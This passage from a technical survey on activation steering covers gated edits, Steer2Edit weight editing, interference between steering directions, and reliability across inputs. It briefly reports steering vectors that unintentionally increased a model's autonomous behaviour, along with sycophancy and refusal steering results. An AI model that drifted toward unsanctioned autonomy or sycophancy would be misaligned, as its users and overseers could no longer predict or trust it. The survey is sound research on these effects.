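| Unsteered | – | 70.7 |
| Prompt | 72.4 | – |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | 41.6 |
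| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | – |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 63.9 |

Gates trained together lowered knowledge by 6.8 points, while constant strengths lowered it by 29.1. After joint training, the two gates were more often strongly active at the same time, and more often with opposite signs. Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign that each gate learns to respond to the other edit. However, joint training, unlike separate training, also uses sample answers that show both attributes, and this extra data may explain some of the gain. Applying the method to Shakespeare and truthfulness would require training on correct answers in Shakespearean English.

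### Moving the edit into selected weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to change permanently. For each attention head's output matrix, and each neuron's output weights in the perceptrons, they compute

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where v is the steering vector for that layer, W is the component's weights and μ is its average input. A positive g means that the component's average output points towards the attribute. The new weights are

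W′ = W + λ v̂v̂ᵀW / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The number λ has the sign of g and is zero if |g| is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and λ grows by 0.5 for every 0.1 above it, components with g = 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 get λ = 1.5, −0.5 and 0.

Apart from the scaling, this is Xu and Sheng's formula from section 2 with a separate strength for each component. It also fixes their formula's flaw of producing the same model for opposite attributes, because reversing v now reverses every g and therefore every λ. Like their edit, it can only strengthen or weaken what a component already outputs along v.

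Sun and colleagues report that truthfulness was 9.8% higher with their method than with the best steering baseline, at equal performance on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They measured truthfulness by whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one, not by the text it generated. They tuned three settings for their method, while the main steering baseline has only one, its strength. Most of the changes for truthfulness and refusal were to a few attention heads, but shortening a model's reasoning required changes to neurons in many layers. They did not test literary style, which might depend on few components or many.

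### Perpendicular directions and independent behaviour

Style and truth edits can interfere even when their directions are perpendicular, although StyliTruth assumes they won't. This can happen even if later layers are linear. For example, if the style edit raises coordinate x, the truth edit raises coordinate y, and a later layer computes x − y, both edits change the same output. Nonlinear layers add interactions that appear only when the edits are combined. If a neuron outputs max(0, x + y − 3), raising either coordinate alone from 0 to 2 leaves the output at 0, but raising both makes it 1.

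Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether steering one of the Big Five personality traits changes the others. They steered each trait up and down and had GPT-4o-mini rate all five from 1 to 5. On Llama-3-8B, the intended trait changed by 3.08 points on average, and so did the unintended trait that changed most. After they made the five steering vectors perpendicular to one another, these averages were 3.14 and 2.86. On Ministral-8B, the other model they tested, the largest side effect fell from 2.62 to 2.24. The perpendicular vectors also produced less fluent answers than an earlier study had reported for the original vectors, with a fluency score of 3.8 compared with 4.9 when extraversion was steered upwards.

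The test was slightly less strict than it looks, because the new vectors are perpendicular to one another but not to the original directions of the other traits. If two original vectors have a cosine of 0.6, each new vector still has a cosine of about 0.32 with the other trait's original direction. Some of the remaining side effects may therefore come from ordinary linear overlap. The judge may also contribute, since a cheerful answer can seem extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable at once.

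*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* uses a stricter correction, combining the steering vectors so that the target coordinate changes and the protected coordinates do not. With s = (1, 0) and t = (−0.6, 0.8), raising the style coordinate by 5 without changing the truth coordinate takes an edit of (5, 3.75). The total edit is the same as in the StyliTruth example, but here the formula sets the amount of compensation without tuning. The paper reports overlaps of 0.7 to 0.85 between its directions. It calls the correction a guaranteed improvement whatever the later layers do, but the guarantee covers only the coordinates at the edited layer, not the resulting behaviour.

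Other evidence also suggests that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to their side effects:

- In Raj (2026), *How Far Can You Steer?*, 1,176 measurements of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour showed a correlation of 0.29 between cosine and side effect. Without the signs, the correlation was 0.04, so the cosine gave a hint of the side effect's direction but almost none of its size.
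- *PERSONA* (2026) found a side effect only 18% as large as the main effect for two traits, nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors had a correlation of 0.6.
- In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five different traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. The vector for persistence changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by 0.52.

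Making steering vectors orthogonal can also weaken their intended effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a substantial loss of steering strength, although Bhandari and colleagues found little. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends the method for steering several traits at once, but acknowledges that some interference remains. Its hardest case is warmth and sycophancy, probably because some of the texts meant to show one trait also show the other. The text pairs used to build a Shakespeare vector could similarly mix style with truthfulness, since a character from 1600 might sincerely believe things now known to be false.

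### Reliability across inputs

An edit that works on average may fail on many individual inputs. Raj cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the effects varied substantially between prompts, concepts and models.

Raj's own results are more encouraging, at least for multiple-choice questions. Raj chose a layer and strength for CAA on one set of questions, then tested those settings on new questions, across four models and seven behaviours. The probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. These averages do not show how many questions had a target answer that became less likely.

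General ability was harder to preserve. Raj required that losses on three benchmarks stay within a fixed limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 edits met the requirement on new data and had a clear behavioural effect. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Even the edits chosen under the three-point limit raised perplexity by 6.6% on average, though this was a much smaller increase than LocUS's in section 4. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, but only 14 of 56 individual drops were statistically clear because each test had 64 questions.

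Steering had less predictable effects on free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, it moved sycophancy from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77, as intended. But steering hallucination in either direction raised it from 1.86 to about 2.08, and steering to increase refusal reduced it slightly. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer did not end within 4,096 tokens. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vector.

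The contrast pairs give some indication of which steering vectors will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering succeeds more often when the differences within the pairs point in similar directions. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their average. For (10, 30) and (10, −30), the cosine similarity is only 0.32, even though the average is more than three times as long. This may be why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the average difference and steering success across 50 behaviours.

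One could compute this agreement for an author before generating any text. A low value would suggest that the author writes in several styles, or that the neutral rewrites changed something different in each passage. In either case, a single vector would probably work on only some prompts.
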